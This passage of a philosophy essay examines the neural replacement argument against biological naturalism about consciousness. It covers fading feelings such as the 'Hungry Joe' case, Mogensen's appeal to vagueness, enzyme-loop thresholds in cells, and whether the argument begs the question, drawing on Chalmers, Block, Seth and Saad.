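But paying closer attention can't help Hungry Joe notice his hunger fading. The same signals hold his attention and make him judge that his hunger is almost unbearable, so he becomes more certain of that judgement as he attends more closely. And all our evidence for J → P comes from living people, in whom the signals and the living process have always occurred together. A naturalist can accept that evidence and still doubt that the judgement would be right if the signals came from something else.

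The premise that a person would notice their feelings fading is therefore more plausible for severe pain than for moods, which people often misjudge. A defender of the replacement argument would do better to use agony or ravenous hunger as an example. Being mistaken about these would seem much stranger, though the person would have no better way to discover the mistake.

### Pain that does not bother the patient

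People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, say that they feel pain but don't mind it. If a doctor pricks their hand, they may call the prick painful but not pull away, or even smile. The six stroke patients Feinstein and colleagues describe may have had something like this. If people with asymbolia describe their pain correctly, it isn't a feeling in the sense used here, because it isn't bad for them.

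Pain asymbolia suggests that pain can stop being unpleasant while the rest of the experience remains. But the patients' behaviour also changes, in that they stop protecting an injured hand and tell the doctor that the pain doesn't bother them. In the replacement series, a person whose pain had stopped being unpleasant would still snatch their hand away, beg for a painkiller and dread the next injection.

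If anything, these patients support the noticing premise. Despite their brain damage, as far as anyone can tell, they accurately describe how their pain has changed. A naturalist can reply that the damage altered the signals in their brains, so their reports would be expected to change too. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a precedent for Hungry Joe.

In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, David Duffy suggests replacing the thought experiment with a real example, hypnotic pain relief. One person says holding a hand in ice water is painful, another says it's painful but doesn't hurt, and a third says it isn't painful. The last two might be suffering and denying it, and a racing heart might reveal this. Or they might not be attending to the signals from the hand, or might be blocking them before they are felt. This shows how hard it can be to check a report of pain against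 the pain itself. But what people say changes here too, so there is at least something to investigate.

### What feeling would no longer explain

Hungry Joe offers far too much money for a sandwich while feeling hardly any hunger. On the naturalist's account, the person feels no hunger at all by the end of the series and still buys the sandwich.

The naturalist can still say that, before the operations, hunger made Ruth eat, just as a lamp that runs on a battery today may have run on mains electricity yesterday. But this leaves open whether the unpleasantness of her hunger had any effect on her eating.

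A reconstructed argument suggests that how the process in Ruth's living cells felt didn't affect her behaviour. If a device can produce the same behaviour by copying the signals those cells sent, the cells must have affected her behaviour only through their signals. So the strength and timing of the signals mattered, but not how the process behind them felt. If that process had felt delightful but sent the same signals, Ruth would still have called it horrible and looked for food to make it stop.

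It then becomes puzzling that a lack of food feels bad. Natural selection can favour signals that make an animal look for food, but it can't favour an unpleasant feeling that accompanies them unless the feeling makes a further difference to what the animal does. The naturalist could explain why hunger feels bad by proposing a law of nature that living processes always feel unpleasant when they drive an animal to avoid something. But this law would refer to avoidance as well as to life, and a functionalist could fairly ask why avoidance alone wasn't enough to make a process feel unpleasant.

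A functionalist who thinks hunger simply is the state that drives an animal to eat doesn't face this puzzle. Chalmers faces a version of it because he thinks experience can't be reduced to functional organisation, which already seems to account for everything people do. He too needs a law that connects avoidance with unpleasantness. But his law holds in every system with the same functional organisation, so he never has to accept that a person could beg for a painkiller without being in pain.

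The naturalist might answer that people often avoid things without feeling, as when they pull a hand away from a hot pan before it starts to hurt. But that response is automatic, and on Solms's theory feeling matters when automatic responses are not enough. Bargaining with a stranger for a sandwich is surely such a situation. If Hungry Joe can do that with almost no hunger, it is hard to say what hunger is for.

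### Which naturalists have to accept this

This problem arises only for naturalists who think someone could lose a feeling and keep every motive that went with it. Godfrey-Smith doesn't think so, because he expects the person's brain and behaviour to change more and more as the replacement goes on. He can say that Ruth eats because she is hungry, and predict that if her hunger disappeared, she would eventually stop looking for food. Seth's weak version of biological naturalism allows the same answer, since it holds that only living things can have the functional organisation that consciousness needs.

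Searle does accept this consequence, because he allows that behaviour could continue after consciousness had gone. His patient who can't cry out even has thoughts and desires that have no effect on what the patient does, so this case separates the mind from action more than Joe's does.

If signals and behaviour can survive without self-production, Seth's strong version implies that a person could go on eating, pleading and making plans without feeling anything. Seth could say that the person has lost functions that depend on living material, but they would still have the motives without the feeling. This is hard to reconcile with his view that emotions feel good or bad because they help to control the body, since the replacement preserves that control. He could avoid the problem by denying that the behaviour would survive, but the strong version would then make the same prediction as the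 weak one.

Damasio has a similar difficulty at the third stage of Ruth's series, where electrodes replace the contact between her nerves and her living body. If she then felt less fear, she would still run from danger just as fast. His best reply is that artificial inputs couldn't match the variety of the body's own, as he argued in *Descartes' Error*.

Mogensen suggests that biological theorists could avoid saying that anyone is badly wrong about their experience by treating it as indeterminate whether people in the middle of the series have experiences. Even if that works, the person at the end of the series has no feelings but keeps all of their old motives, so feeling still isn't needed to explain what they do.

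## Whether feeling could end without fading

Joe's case arises only if experience gets weaker before it ends. If Ruth's hunger stayed at full strength until it stopped, nobody in the series would mistake a faint hunger for a ravenous one. The continuity premise rules out such a sudden end, because it holds that experience would not vanish all at once when a surgeon swapped one small part.

Some versions of the replacement argument assume more than that. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the argument as a sorites, in which each swap is negligible and so leaves consciousness the same. Anyone who doubts that silicon can support consciousness will reject the first step, because even a negligible swap changes something. Chalmers assumes less. As Mogensen reads him, he allows that one swap might end an already very faint experience, and denies only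 that one swap could end a vivid one.

### Chalmers's case against a sudden end

Chalmers's main objections to a sudden end are that any cut-off would be arbitrary and that the laws linking matter to experience would have to be discontinuous. He applies the same reasoning to small differences within experience. It would also be a sudden end if Ruth could feel every shade of hunger from peckish to ravenous until all of them disappeared at once.

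An obvious objection is that nature has many sudden changes, such as water staying liquid as it cools and then freezing at 0°C. Chalmers answers in a note about nonlinear systems, where a tiny change in one quantity can produce a large change in another. The large change still passes through the values in between, and it usually results from many smaller, gradual effects, as when ice spreads through water a few molecules at a time. If experience behaved like this, it would fade very steeply, but there would still be a Joe at some intermediate stage.

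In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024), Sebastián and Martínez object that what usually matters about such a system is where it settles, and that this can change abruptly even if all the equations are continuous. Mogensen describes their example, in which H is the vividness of someone's experience and L represents the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values:

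dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

A vivid experience settles at H = 1 when L is 0, at about 0.77 when L is −0.24, and at 0.71 when L is −0.25. When L is just below −0.25, it can settle only at 0. It cannot settle at 0.3 for any value of L, so Chalmers is wrong if he means that continuous laws can never produce a jump of this kind.

But Mogensen points out that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0, and that the equation doesn't make this fall fast or slow in any ordinary sense. If L is only just below the threshold, the fall starts slowly, and for a while someone with a faint experience would report a vivid one. He adds that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this.

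Mogensen is less impressed by Chalmers's remark that a surgeon could make experience blink on and off by swapping one neuron back and forth. Some researchers think experience normally comes in frames with gaps between them. People wouldn't notice the gaps, because they wouldn't be conscious during them.

The complaint about laws also depends on how experience relates to the brain. Chalmers treats them as two things connected by laws of nature, so a sudden end to experience would require a law with a jump in it. But if hunger is a kind of brain activity, as water is H₂O, no law connects the two, and whether Ruth's hunger has ended depends on what counts as that kind of activity.

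### Mogensen's argument from vagueness

Mogensen starts from a biological theory of this sort and makes two assumptions. One is that consciousness has a vague boundary, so that in some cases it is neither true nor false that someone is conscious. In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) also argues that such cases exist. Mogensen's reason is that humans evolved from single-celled organisms by very small steps. If the boundary is not vague, then either one of those steps separated the conscious from the unconscious, which is hard to believe, or everything is conscious, or nothing is.

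The other assumption is that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. Watching the basketball game is one such pattern, and seeing the uniforms as tepid pink would be a different one. The chips preserve the original pattern and change only the material, so Joe's brain never switches to the pattern for tepid pink. At some point it becomes unclear whether a pattern in half-silicon tissue still counts as brain activity. Joe sees bright red if it does and nothing if it doesn't. In the unclear cases, it is indeterminate whether he is conscious at all, but he definitely isn't having a faint experience.

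Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. Eventually it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, though there is never a bronze of anybody else there.

Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary meaning of "brain activity" is compatible with three exact rules, which require at least 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the neurons to be living. On one common theory of vagueness, supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true under every such rule, false if false under every rule, and otherwise indeterminate.

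| Person | Living neurons | Rules satisfied | "This person has the original experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 of 3 | True |
| 2 | 80% | 3 of 3 | True |
| 3 | 60% | 2 of 3 | Indeterminate |
| 4 | 40% | 1 of 3 | Indeterminate |
| 5 | 20% | 0 of 3 | False |
| 6 | 0% | 0 of 3 | False |

The statement that Person 3 has the experience and Person 4 doesn't is true under the 50 per cent rule but false under the other two, so it isn't true outright. The same kind of result holds for every pair of neighbours, and in that sense experience doesn't end suddenly. But nobody in the table has a fainter experience than Person 1. If truth comes in degrees, it becomes less true along the series that the person has the experience, but the uniforms don't look any less bright.

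So Chalmers can't argue from Robot, who has no experience, to Joe, who has a faint one. Mogensen can also accept the noticing premise, because nobody who is definitely conscious is badly wrong about their experience. Persons 3 and 4 will insist that they are vividly conscious, and they may be mistaken about how definite their consciousness is. But Chalmers's evidence about self-knowledge comes from ordinary conscious beings, and there are no uncontroversial examples of borderline consciousness to compare them with.

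Mogensen distinguishes this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that Joe's experience is just like the original person's but there is less of it, much as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Bostrom's suggestion doesn't answer Chalmers, because if the experience keeps its character however little of it there is, either some of it remains in Robot or it disappears suddenly at the last step.

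Supervaluationism has an awkward consequence. All three rules in the example put the end of experience somewhere, so the theory makes "experience ends between some pair of neighbours" true, although it isn't true of any particular pair.

On another theory, epistemicism, vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. A single swap would then end a vivid experience. Mogensen argues that this needn't be mysterious. Someone might write a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over in pencil, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until no sentence is left. Experience could likewise keep its content while whatever carries that content wears out. The comparison is less convincing for pain. A faint sentence can describe an unbearable pain, but it is hard to see how a pain itself could become faint in any respect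 and still be unbearable.

### Why the argument needs holism

So far the surgeon could have been choosing neurons at random. Suppose the surgeon starts by replacing all the neurons that handle vision. The living neurons that handle sound and pain are untouched, so it seems Joe would still hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing. He would also be convinced that he could see, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds implausible.

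Mogensen rules this out by assuming what he calls neural holism, on which the neurons that handle pain produce a conscious headache only as part of a brain-wide pattern of activity. If so, Joe's headache can't continue while his sight disappears. Either he has the whole experience, or he has none of it, or it is indeterminate which. Neural holism doesn't imply that someone with damage to the visual cortex loses all experience, because that person's brain forms a complete pattern without any visual information, whereas Joe's pattern includes visual information that silicon carries.

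If the parts of a person's total experience are conscious only because the whole is, and those experiences are patterns of brain activity, then neural holism follows. The first claim is more general than neural holism and would explain why everything someone experiences at one moment belongs together. Chalmers accepts that claim, with some caveats, so it is hard for him to object.

In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen called reliance on holism the greatest weakness of his response. Block, whom he describes as today's best-known defender of a biological theory, prefers an account on which local activity can be conscious by itself. Block can still resist Chalmers, but only by rejecting the noticing premise.

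Mogensen's answer relies on holism, so it is also unavailable to some of the naturalists who care most about the body. A naturalist might think that feeling depends on metabolism but sight doesn't. Hungry Joe would then see the sandwich clearly as his hunger ended, so he would definitely be conscious and definitely wrong about his hunger. Mogensen's answer fits better with Seth's suggestion that all experience rests on a basic feeling of being alive, since losing that feeling would affect sight and hunger together.

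A further problem arises if the experience is agony. For Persons 3 and 4, it would be indeterminate whether they were in agony but definitely false that they were in mild pain. A doctor deciding whether to give one of them morphine would be dealing with either agony or nothing, with no fact about which. This is hard to believe, though perhaps no harder than the case of Joe.

The final version of Mogensen's paper appeared only in late 2025, and no journal article seems to have answered it yet. In an online discussion of the working paper, commenters mostly argued about functionalism on other grounds. One said that if mental states were neuroscientific kinds, we could already know that aliens without neurons weren't conscious, which seems absurd. This is a good objection to tying consciousness to neurons, but Mogensen uses neurons only as an illustration and notes that the same defence works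 for any theory that requires a biological substrate.

### A cell that stops making its own enzymes

Metabolism might seem to have a sharper boundary than brain activity, because self-production depends on a closed loop. Each process makes something that another process needs, and the last one supplies the first. *Process, Consciousness, and Integrated Information* describes processes whose variables form closed loops of this general kind, and stresses that they aren't isolated from the world. A cell takes in food and gets rid of waste, but if one link in its loop fails, the loop is broken even though most of the parts are still there.

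An imaginary cell, which is a reconstruction, illustrates this. It has only five enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Each enzyme helps to make the next, and the fifth helps to make the first. All of them wear out, so the cell has to keep making all five.

A surgeon replaces the first enzyme with a tiny device that does the same work, and technicians outside the cell maintain it. The cell still makes the other four enzymes and sends its neighbours the same signals. But nothing in the cell makes the device. If the technicians stopped maintaining it, it would eventually fail, and the second enzyme would run out, then the third, fourth and fifth.

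Self-production ended with that first swap if it is defined strictly, because the cell no longer makes everything in the loop. On a looser definition, four-fifths of it remains, and each further swap removes another fifth.

The strict definition is hard to defend. People with Gaucher disease have too little of an enzyme that breaks down a fatty substance, and many receive infusions of a manufactured version. Some of their cells therefore depend on a factory for a finished enzyme, yet are plainly alive. A strict theorist could reply that this enzyme disposes of waste and isn't part of the loop that makes new parts. They would then have to say which enzymes belong to the loop. In a real cell, where many hundreds of chemicals interact, that may be no clearer than what counts as a brain.

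One boundary in the imaginary cell doesn't depend on definitions. Suppose that each enzyme can make up to 10 per cent more of the next one than the cell loses through wear. The surgeon now takes over the first enzyme gradually, so that the cell can make only a fraction q of what it used to. If the technicians left, each full turn of the loop would multiply the cell's depleted supply of enzymes by:

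G = q × 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61q

The cell recovers if G is above 1 and runs down if G is below 1, so the threshold is at about q = 0.62. The cell would survive at q = 0.65, but at 0.60 it would lose about 3 per cent of its enzymes with each turn, and half of them after twenty turns. A small change in q determines whether the cell would live or die, even though every process in it is continuous.

But this threshold concerns what would happen if the technicians left. While they stay, cells just above and just below it do almost exactly the same things. It would be very odd if Ruth's head stopped hurting because the technicians had become indispensable, even though they never left.

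A sharp boundary for one cell doesn't provide one for a person either. The human brain has more than 80 billion neurons, and the surgeon could push them over the threshold one at a time. The naturalist would then have to say how many self-producing neurons feeling requires, and Chalmers's complaint about arbitrary cut-offs would apply again. If the surgeon pushed them all over at once, feeling might well end suddenly, but the continuity premise doesn't cover such an enormous change to the brain.

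### Whether feeling has to end as life ends

So life probably has a vague boundary, at least in a series like this one. *Animalism and Brains* suggests another description. If a roomful of machinery did the work of Jones's heart, few people would say Jones had grown to fill the room. The machinery is a prosthesis, and it wouldn't become part of her body by taking on more functions. By the same reasoning, the technicians' devices never become parts of the cell, and the living thing gets smaller with each swap. It is still vague how small it can get before nothing living is left.

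Philosophers who think that people are essentially animals face this problem too. In *Reduce, Reuse, or Recycle?*, Skrzypek (2024) counts indeterminacy as a major worry for them and argues that an immaterial soul would avoid it. Few biological naturalists would want a sharp boundary if it required such a soul.

If only living things can feel, feeling has to end no later than life does. If it is indeterminate whether Ruth is alive, it can't be definitely true that she feels shaky. But feeling could end much earlier, as it does in a deep coma, and it could fade while life continued.

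Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, gives a reason to expect the two to end together in humans. Hermida argues that an organism lasts as long as it can regulate its own life processes, whatever happens to most of its matter, as when an extremely fat cat survives an operation to remove three quarters of its mass. The human brainstem is essential to this regulation, and Hermida thinks it also produces primitive feelings that represent the body's condition, so that feeling is part of how a human being stays alive. This links feeling more closely to regulation than to self-production, though. After the fifth stage of the first series, Ruth's brainstem still sends all its regulating signals, but her neurons no longer have a metabolism for it to protect.

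Whether feeling would fade depends on what metabolism contributes to it. If every living neuron added a little to Ruth's pain, removing the metabolism from half of them might halve the pain, and she would be in Joe's position. If pain requires only that the whole pattern runs in self-producing tissue, the pain would stay at full strength until it became indeterminate whether the tissue was still self-producing. A naturalist who wants to use Mogensen's answer must therefore hold the second view, and none of the evidence from patients bears on which view is right.

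### The same argument about life

A parallel argument about life, also a reconstruction, helps to show how much the argument about feeling depends on the judgements of the person in the series. Engineers convert a living frog, one small part at a time, into a machine with the same functional organisation. Nothing in the machine produces itself, so by a biologist's standard it isn't alive. Life presumably wouldn't end with a single replacement, so at some stage in between the frog would be only doubtfully alive, though it would still catch flies as well as before.

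Hardly anyone would find this frog absurd, or conclude that the machine must be alive after all. Whether something is alive can depend on what goes on inside it, and that can change while its behaviour stays the same. If being in pain is similar, it isn't absurd to think that it too could end while the behaviour continued.

Chalmers would say that his argument rests on Joe's beliefs rather than his behavior, and that the comparison leaves those beliefs out. Joe judges that his head is throbbing, while the frog presumably has no view about whether it is alive.

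But making a judgement about the property can't be enough. Ruth could say "I'm alive" at every stage of her series, and by the biologist's standard she would be wrong at the end. Her mistake isn't strange. She believes she is alive partly because she learned at school that people are made of living cells, and a biochemist could change her mind by showing her a sample of her own tissue.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) presents a thought experiment in which a defender of integrated information theory has his neurons replaced. According to the theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure and not on the program it runs, so his experience will gradually fade as software takes over. He would still insist that he was conscious. A laboratory report might convince him that his cells were dead, but it would be much harder to convince him that he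 had no headache, because he feels headaches directly.

The experience case adds a judgement that people seem to make directly, without outside evidence, which is why being wrong about pain seems so much stranger than being wrong about metabolism. Mogensen's series removes some of this strangeness, because halfway along, Ruth's claim that her head is throbbing would be neither true nor false, and by the time it was false she would no longer be conscious.

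Another commenter on Mogensen's paper raised a difficulty that remains. Introspection responds only to causal details that a good enough simulation of a brain would share. If the living brain were conscious and the simulation weren't, the living brain's beliefs about its experience would be true only by a surprising coincidence. Ruth's original belief that her cells were alive involves no such coincidence, because it came from people who had studied cells. Vagueness can explain why nobody in the series has to be conscious and badly wrong about her experience, but it doesn't explain why the original Ruth is right about hers.

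## Whether the argument begs the question against biological naturalism

A naturalist can resist the conclusion about Ruth by doubting one of the argument's premises. Some naturalists object more broadly that the argument begs the question, meaning that it relies on a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has any reason to accept. For example, if a man argues that his brother never lies because his brother told him so, he gives people who doubt his brother's honesty no reason to believe him.

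The argument begs the question against biological naturalism if people could have no reason to believe one of its premises other than already believing the conclusion. It isn't enough that naturalists must reject at least one premise, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must do the same.

### The charge and Saad's answer

Block's "Fading Qualia: A Response to Michael Tye" (2019) replies to a chapter that PEL's *Guest Ned Block on Consciousness (Part Two)* (2019) describes as a variation on Chalmers's argument. Seth credits Block with the point that the thought experiment begs the question. He explains that if consciousness depends on the substrate, the replacement would affect the person's experience.

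That is true, but it only states what a naturalist predicts. Suppose someone who thinks lying is always wrong hears about a woman who lied to soldiers to protect a family in her attic. They could correctly say that if lying is always wrong, she did wrong. The story can still make people doubt the rule, because most of them judge, without consulting a theory of lying, that she did right.

In *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, the philosopher Bradford Saad defends the replacement argument against the charge of begging the question, on the grounds that it doesn't simply assert that the naturalist is wrong. It compares what people think about a case before they apply any theory with what a theory predicts, and the two conflict. People judge that a rational person could not be badly wrong about a throbbing headache, while the naturalist's theory seems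 to imply that Joe would be. Saad adds that Block has told him he changed his mind about the charge, but Saad doesn't report why.

Saad's answer works against the charge as Seth states it, but people's judgement about Joe may still depend on what they already think about silicon. De Weerd, using a term from Udell and Schwitzgebel, describes an "audience problem" in which the argument mainly convinces people who already suspect that consciousness doesn't need biology.

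But an argument can fail to convince people without being circular. A biological naturalist might find Joe's mistake strange, but find a conscious machine even stranger. The argument would then give them a reason to change their mind, though not a sufficient one.

### Block's position

Block's best-known argument against functionalism has much the same form as Chalmers's argument for it. Pautz and Stoljar describe the case in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*. A billion people in China receive two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body. For an hour, they collectively do what the parts of one person's brain do. Block thinks we should regard this system as having no experience at all, and that this intuition justifies rejecting functionalism unless there is some reason to disregard the intuition.

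A functionalist could object that Block is begging the question, because if functionalism is true, the system does have experiences. This objection would be no better than Seth's objection to Chalmers. If intuitions about strange cases can count against functionalism, they can also count in its favour, and Joe's case might even be a reason to disregard the intuition about China.

Pautz and Stoljar also explain that Block is a functionalist about belief but not about experience. He holds that the system of radios has beliefs and desires even though it feels nothing. This makes it hard for him to say that Joe only seems to judge that his head is throbbing. Block apparently has to accept that Joe really makes this judgement and is wrong, which means rejecting the noticing premise.

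Block's recent views appear in "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026, sometimes cited as 2025). Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, summarises Block as thinking that the debate is about whether consciousness depends on a computational role or on the material that fills that role. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* counts him among those who think consciousness may depend on "subcomputational" mechanisms, the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations.

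None of this commits Block to the view that feeling requires metabolism. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with him, said that Block is open to consciousness in a system where different chemical reactions carry out the same sort of physiology. On that view, Ruth could keep her feelings when the surgeon gives her cells a new chemistry. Block's forthcoming reply to Seth is called "A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)". The title suggests that some invertebrates may lack the same thing that AI lacks, which could not be metabolism because all invertebrates have one.

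Critics have questioned the distinction between a role and the material that fills it. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block admits that subcomputational processes might count as computational, depending on what "computation" means. De Weerd objects that the distinction makes biology subordinate from the start, as if it only filled roles defined without it. Keeping a cell in existence is also a role, and a naturalist can say it is the one that matters.

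### Which naturalists have a complaint

A defender of substrate flexibility can't just assume that silicon could do what neurons do, because a Flavor One naturalist denies it. Schwitzgebel says that Block, Cao and Godfrey-Smith argue that a strict duplicate made of silicon is probably impossible. Replying "let's just imagine that it's possible" would beg the question against them.

Seth says in a footnote that it is hard to learn about our world by imagining things its laws probably forbid. This is a better objection than the one he credits to Block, but it applies only to people who assume the duplicate premise. Chalmers argues for something like that premise when he claims that a close approximation would be good enough, and a Flavor One naturalist has to answer that argument.

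The argument for organisational invariance can't beg the question against Flavor One naturalists, because they can accept its conclusion and still deny that anyone could build the duplicate.

How the replacement argument affects Flavor Two naturalists depends on what they think a machine would lack. Schwitzgebel mentions the possibility that consciousness requires massive parallelism, which a fast computer taking one step at a time would lack. Someone who believes this can accept the replacement argument, since chips that replace neurons one for one also work in parallel. The argument is a problem for naturalists who think feeling needs something the chips lack, such as living chemistry. They accept that the duplicate would behave normally, so they have to address the noticing premise.

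The noticing premise doesn't beg the question against biological naturalists. People with bad headaches are seldom wrong about having them, which is a reason to accept the premise whatever one thinks about silicon. Naturalists can still restrict the premise to living people, since all the evidence for it comes from them. The restriction is reasonable if naturalists have independent grounds for thinking that life matters to feeling. Otherwise, they are making an exception to a well-supported rule only because it conflicts with their theory.

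### Metabolism as machinery or as part of the organisation

According to the duplicate premise, a part made of other material could do everything *relevant* that the living part does. When the part is the chemistry inside Ruth's neurons, "relevant" can mean either whatever affects her other parts, including their signals and her behaviour, or whatever affects how she feels.

A naturalist may accept the premise in the first sense. In the second sense, it says that the electrical supply provides everything metabolism contributed to her feelings, which is exactly what they dispute. The following short argument therefore begs the question:

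1. The electrical supply does everything relevant that metabolism did.
2. So Ruth feels the same as before.

The conclusion doesn't follow if "relevant" has the first sense, and if it has the second, nobody who doubts the conclusion has a reason to accept the premise. The argument can look convincing because a reader accepts the premise with "relevant" in the first sense, then draws the conclusion as though the word had the second.

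Chalmers's argument doesn't make this mistake. It needs the premise only in the first sense, because it relies on Joe rather than on the word "relevant" to show that feeling would survive. A metabolic version that includes Hungry Joe isn't circular either. But anyone who concludes that Ruth still feels hungry simply because her signals are the same has assumed that metabolism matters to feeling only because it produces those signals.

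A defender of the argument could try to avoid begging the question by counting metabolism as part of Ruth's functional organisation. But then, as the dilemma of grain implies, any functional duplicate of Ruth would have to metabolise too, and a biological naturalist could agree that the duplicate feels hungry without giving up their view.

### Looking for a neutral description

According to a summary at Downes.ca (2024), the argument is supposed to start from premises that are neutral on whether Robot is conscious. Ruth can be described neutrally. After the fifth stage, her neurons send the signals they would have sent before. They no longer make ATP, and machines replace their worn-out parts. When a sensor registers insulin, she says she feels shaky and reaches for a sugary drink. A functionalist and a biological naturalist can both accept this description, because it leaves open whether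 the missing processes mattered.

However, the argument needs more than this description. To show that something strange would happen if Ruth's feelings had faded, a functionalist has to say that she is rational and *judges* that she is shaky. Block can accept this, since he thinks beliefs depend on function. A naturalist who thinks that judgement also depends on life will accept only that she says she is shaky.

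No version of the argument is neutral for everyone. It is a fair challenge to people like Block, who separate feeling from thinking and tie only feeling to biology. To challenge someone who ties both to biology, it must also show that thinking depends only on functional organisation, and Chalmers's reply to Searle offers part of an argument for that.

Measurement might settle some of the disagreement. Seth describes recent methods for estimating how close a description of a system comes to being causally closed. If these methods showed that a brain's signals could be predicted just as well without information about its metabolism, it would be harder to deny that a device could reproduce those signals. That would count against Flavor One, but it wouldn't show whether metabolism contributes to feeling without affecting the signals.

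### Whether the naturalist has to show that metabolism is necessary

A functionalist can ask in return why anyone should think metabolism matters to feeling. A naturalist who claims only that the replacement argument fails need only show that one of its premises lacks support, but one who claims that Ruth feels nothing after the fifth stage needs positive evidence that feeling requires something she has lost.

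Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, states the claim that biological naturalists would have to defend. This "biological requirement" is that, under the laws of nature, nothing can have experiences without having biological states. A naturalist therefore doesn't have to show that hunger *is* a biological state. The requirement would still hold if hunger depended on several things at once, such as metabolism and the right signals.

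Dung's version of Seth's argument depends on some feature F being necessary for consciousness. Seth's candidates for F include self-production, the electrical fields of mitochondria, and "mortal" computation, which can't be separated from the particular hardware that performs it. Dung finds no reason to think that any of them is necessary.

Other commentators ask whether these features distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. Saad quotes Fleming and Shea, who say Seth needs a test of whether the features are present only when consciousness is. They note that prediction plausibly occurs throughout the brain, and self-production in organisms generally. Michel adds that sponges, bacteria and yeast might also be good at minimising free energy. He sees no evidence that unconscious mental processes work on different principles from conscious ones.

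These objections show that Seth hasn't explained why some living things are conscious and others aren't. They are weaker as objections to the claim that feeling requires self-production. Let C mean that a person is conscious, and F that their cells are producing themselves. If self-production is necessary for consciousness, then:

P(F | C) = 1

But people under general anaesthetic also have self-producing cells, so among living people:

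P(F | not C) = 1

Comparing people who are awake with people under anaesthetic can't show whether self-production is necessary for feeling, because both groups are self-producing. Similarly, nobody could discover that a match needs oxygen to burn by comparing lit and unlit matches in a room that always contains oxygen, because they would have to remove the oxygen to find out.

Comparing species doesn't help much either. De Weerd describes a test that Jonathan Birch proposes for biological theories. If consciousness requires warm blood, as the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has suggested, then only warm-blooded animals should show independent signs of consciousness, such as, perhaps, the ability to learn a link between two events separated by a gap in time. This test can't be applied to metabolism, because every animal has one.

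Even a successful test could leave the main question unanswered. On Humphrey's theory, warm blood matters because it makes nerve signals faster and keeps the brain's feedback loops stable. De Weerd points out that a machine might achieve the same speed and stability without being warm-blooded. Similarly, metabolism might be necessary in animals only because their neurons have no other source of power.

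### Reichert's criticism and the naturalist's answers

In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, Reichert argues that Seth spends much of his article showing that living things differ from computers, when he needs to show why the difference matters to consciousness. Reichert asks why it should matter that an animal's cells regenerate. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that simulations of interoception and metabolism differ physically from the real processes, but that this alone doesn't show that consciousness needs the real ones.

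In Reichert's reconstruction, Seth's argument uses the free energy principle to connect the brain's predictions with more general processes found throughout life, then concludes that consciousness requires those processes. Reichert can't find what justifies this conclusion. Two processes can follow the same principle without one requiring the other.

Seth also doesn't claim that all living things are conscious, so he needs some further feature to separate a conscious animal from a bacterium. He suggests it might be a way of integrating many kinds of information relevant to survival. Reichert suspects that once Seth adds such a feature, the connection with life in general may no longer help explain consciousness. Ruth's brain still integrates that information after the fifth stage, so a biological naturalist has to explain why this isn't enough for her to feel shaky.

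One answer is that metabolism helps to explain what feeling is for. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith argues that it makes sense for subjective experience to be based in cognitive processes that are part of a metabolism. A living thing has to keep itself going, which gives it a point of view from which some things are good and others bad. This answer is the most promising because it offers a reason why metabolism might matter, beyond the fact that all known conscious beings have one. But it is incomplete, because on Solms's theory a system could have needs, and feelings about them, without a metabolism.

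Naturalists can also reply that functionalists have no better evidence. Every creature that we know to be conscious has both a metabolism and a functional organisation, so observing these creatures can't show that the organisation alone is enough for consciousness. De Weerd reports a version of this argument that Tom McClelland makes about global workspace theory, which holds that a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its other systems. McClelland argues that even if this theory is right about animals, we can't use it to determine whether broadcasting would be enough in a machine. He concludes that we should be agnostic unless someone can explain why certain physical processes come with experience at all.

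Agnosticism is a reasonable response to the evidence from animals and patients, but it doesn't support a naturalist's claim to know that Ruth has stopped feeling. It also doesn't make every hypothesis equally likely. Saad argues that if dualism is true, we should expect the basic laws connecting matter with experience to be elegant, whereas biological naturalism would require laws about messy biological details. A naturalist who thinks that experience is a biological process can avoid this objection, because the two would then need no law to connect them.

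Schwitzgebel places the burden of proof on Flavor Two naturalists for a different reason. He accepts that only one of two equally capable systems could be conscious, but he thinks this isn't the most natural conclusion, so it needs an argument. A Flavor One naturalist must instead show that consciousness requires an ability that a non-living system couldn't have.

This division seems fair. A naturalist can reject a premise of the replacement argument without first proving that metabolism is necessary for feeling. But Flavor Two naturalists accept that Ruth would keep pleading for food after her hunger had gone. They need a reason to believe this that outweighs its oddness, and so far neither Seth's article nor the commentaries on it provide one.

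### The replies compared

A naturalist can reply to the replacement argument in several ways, including Mogensen's answer from vagueness, but can't combine them all. For example, someone who says that Joe is badly wrong about his pain can't also say that Joe makes no judgement about it. The table lists what a naturalist has to reject to give each reply, and the reply's drawbacks.

| Reply | What it rejects | Cost |
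|---|---|---|
| Non-living parts couldn't do everything that neurons do. | The duplicate premise | The reply fails if engineers find parts that are close enough, and it doesn't show that metabolism itself matters to feeling. |
| Self-production is one of the functions that feeling needs. | The duplicate premise, if the new parts only preserve signals | The naturalist has to explain why this function matters when it makes no difference to the signals, and may have to accept feeling in machines that produce themselves. |
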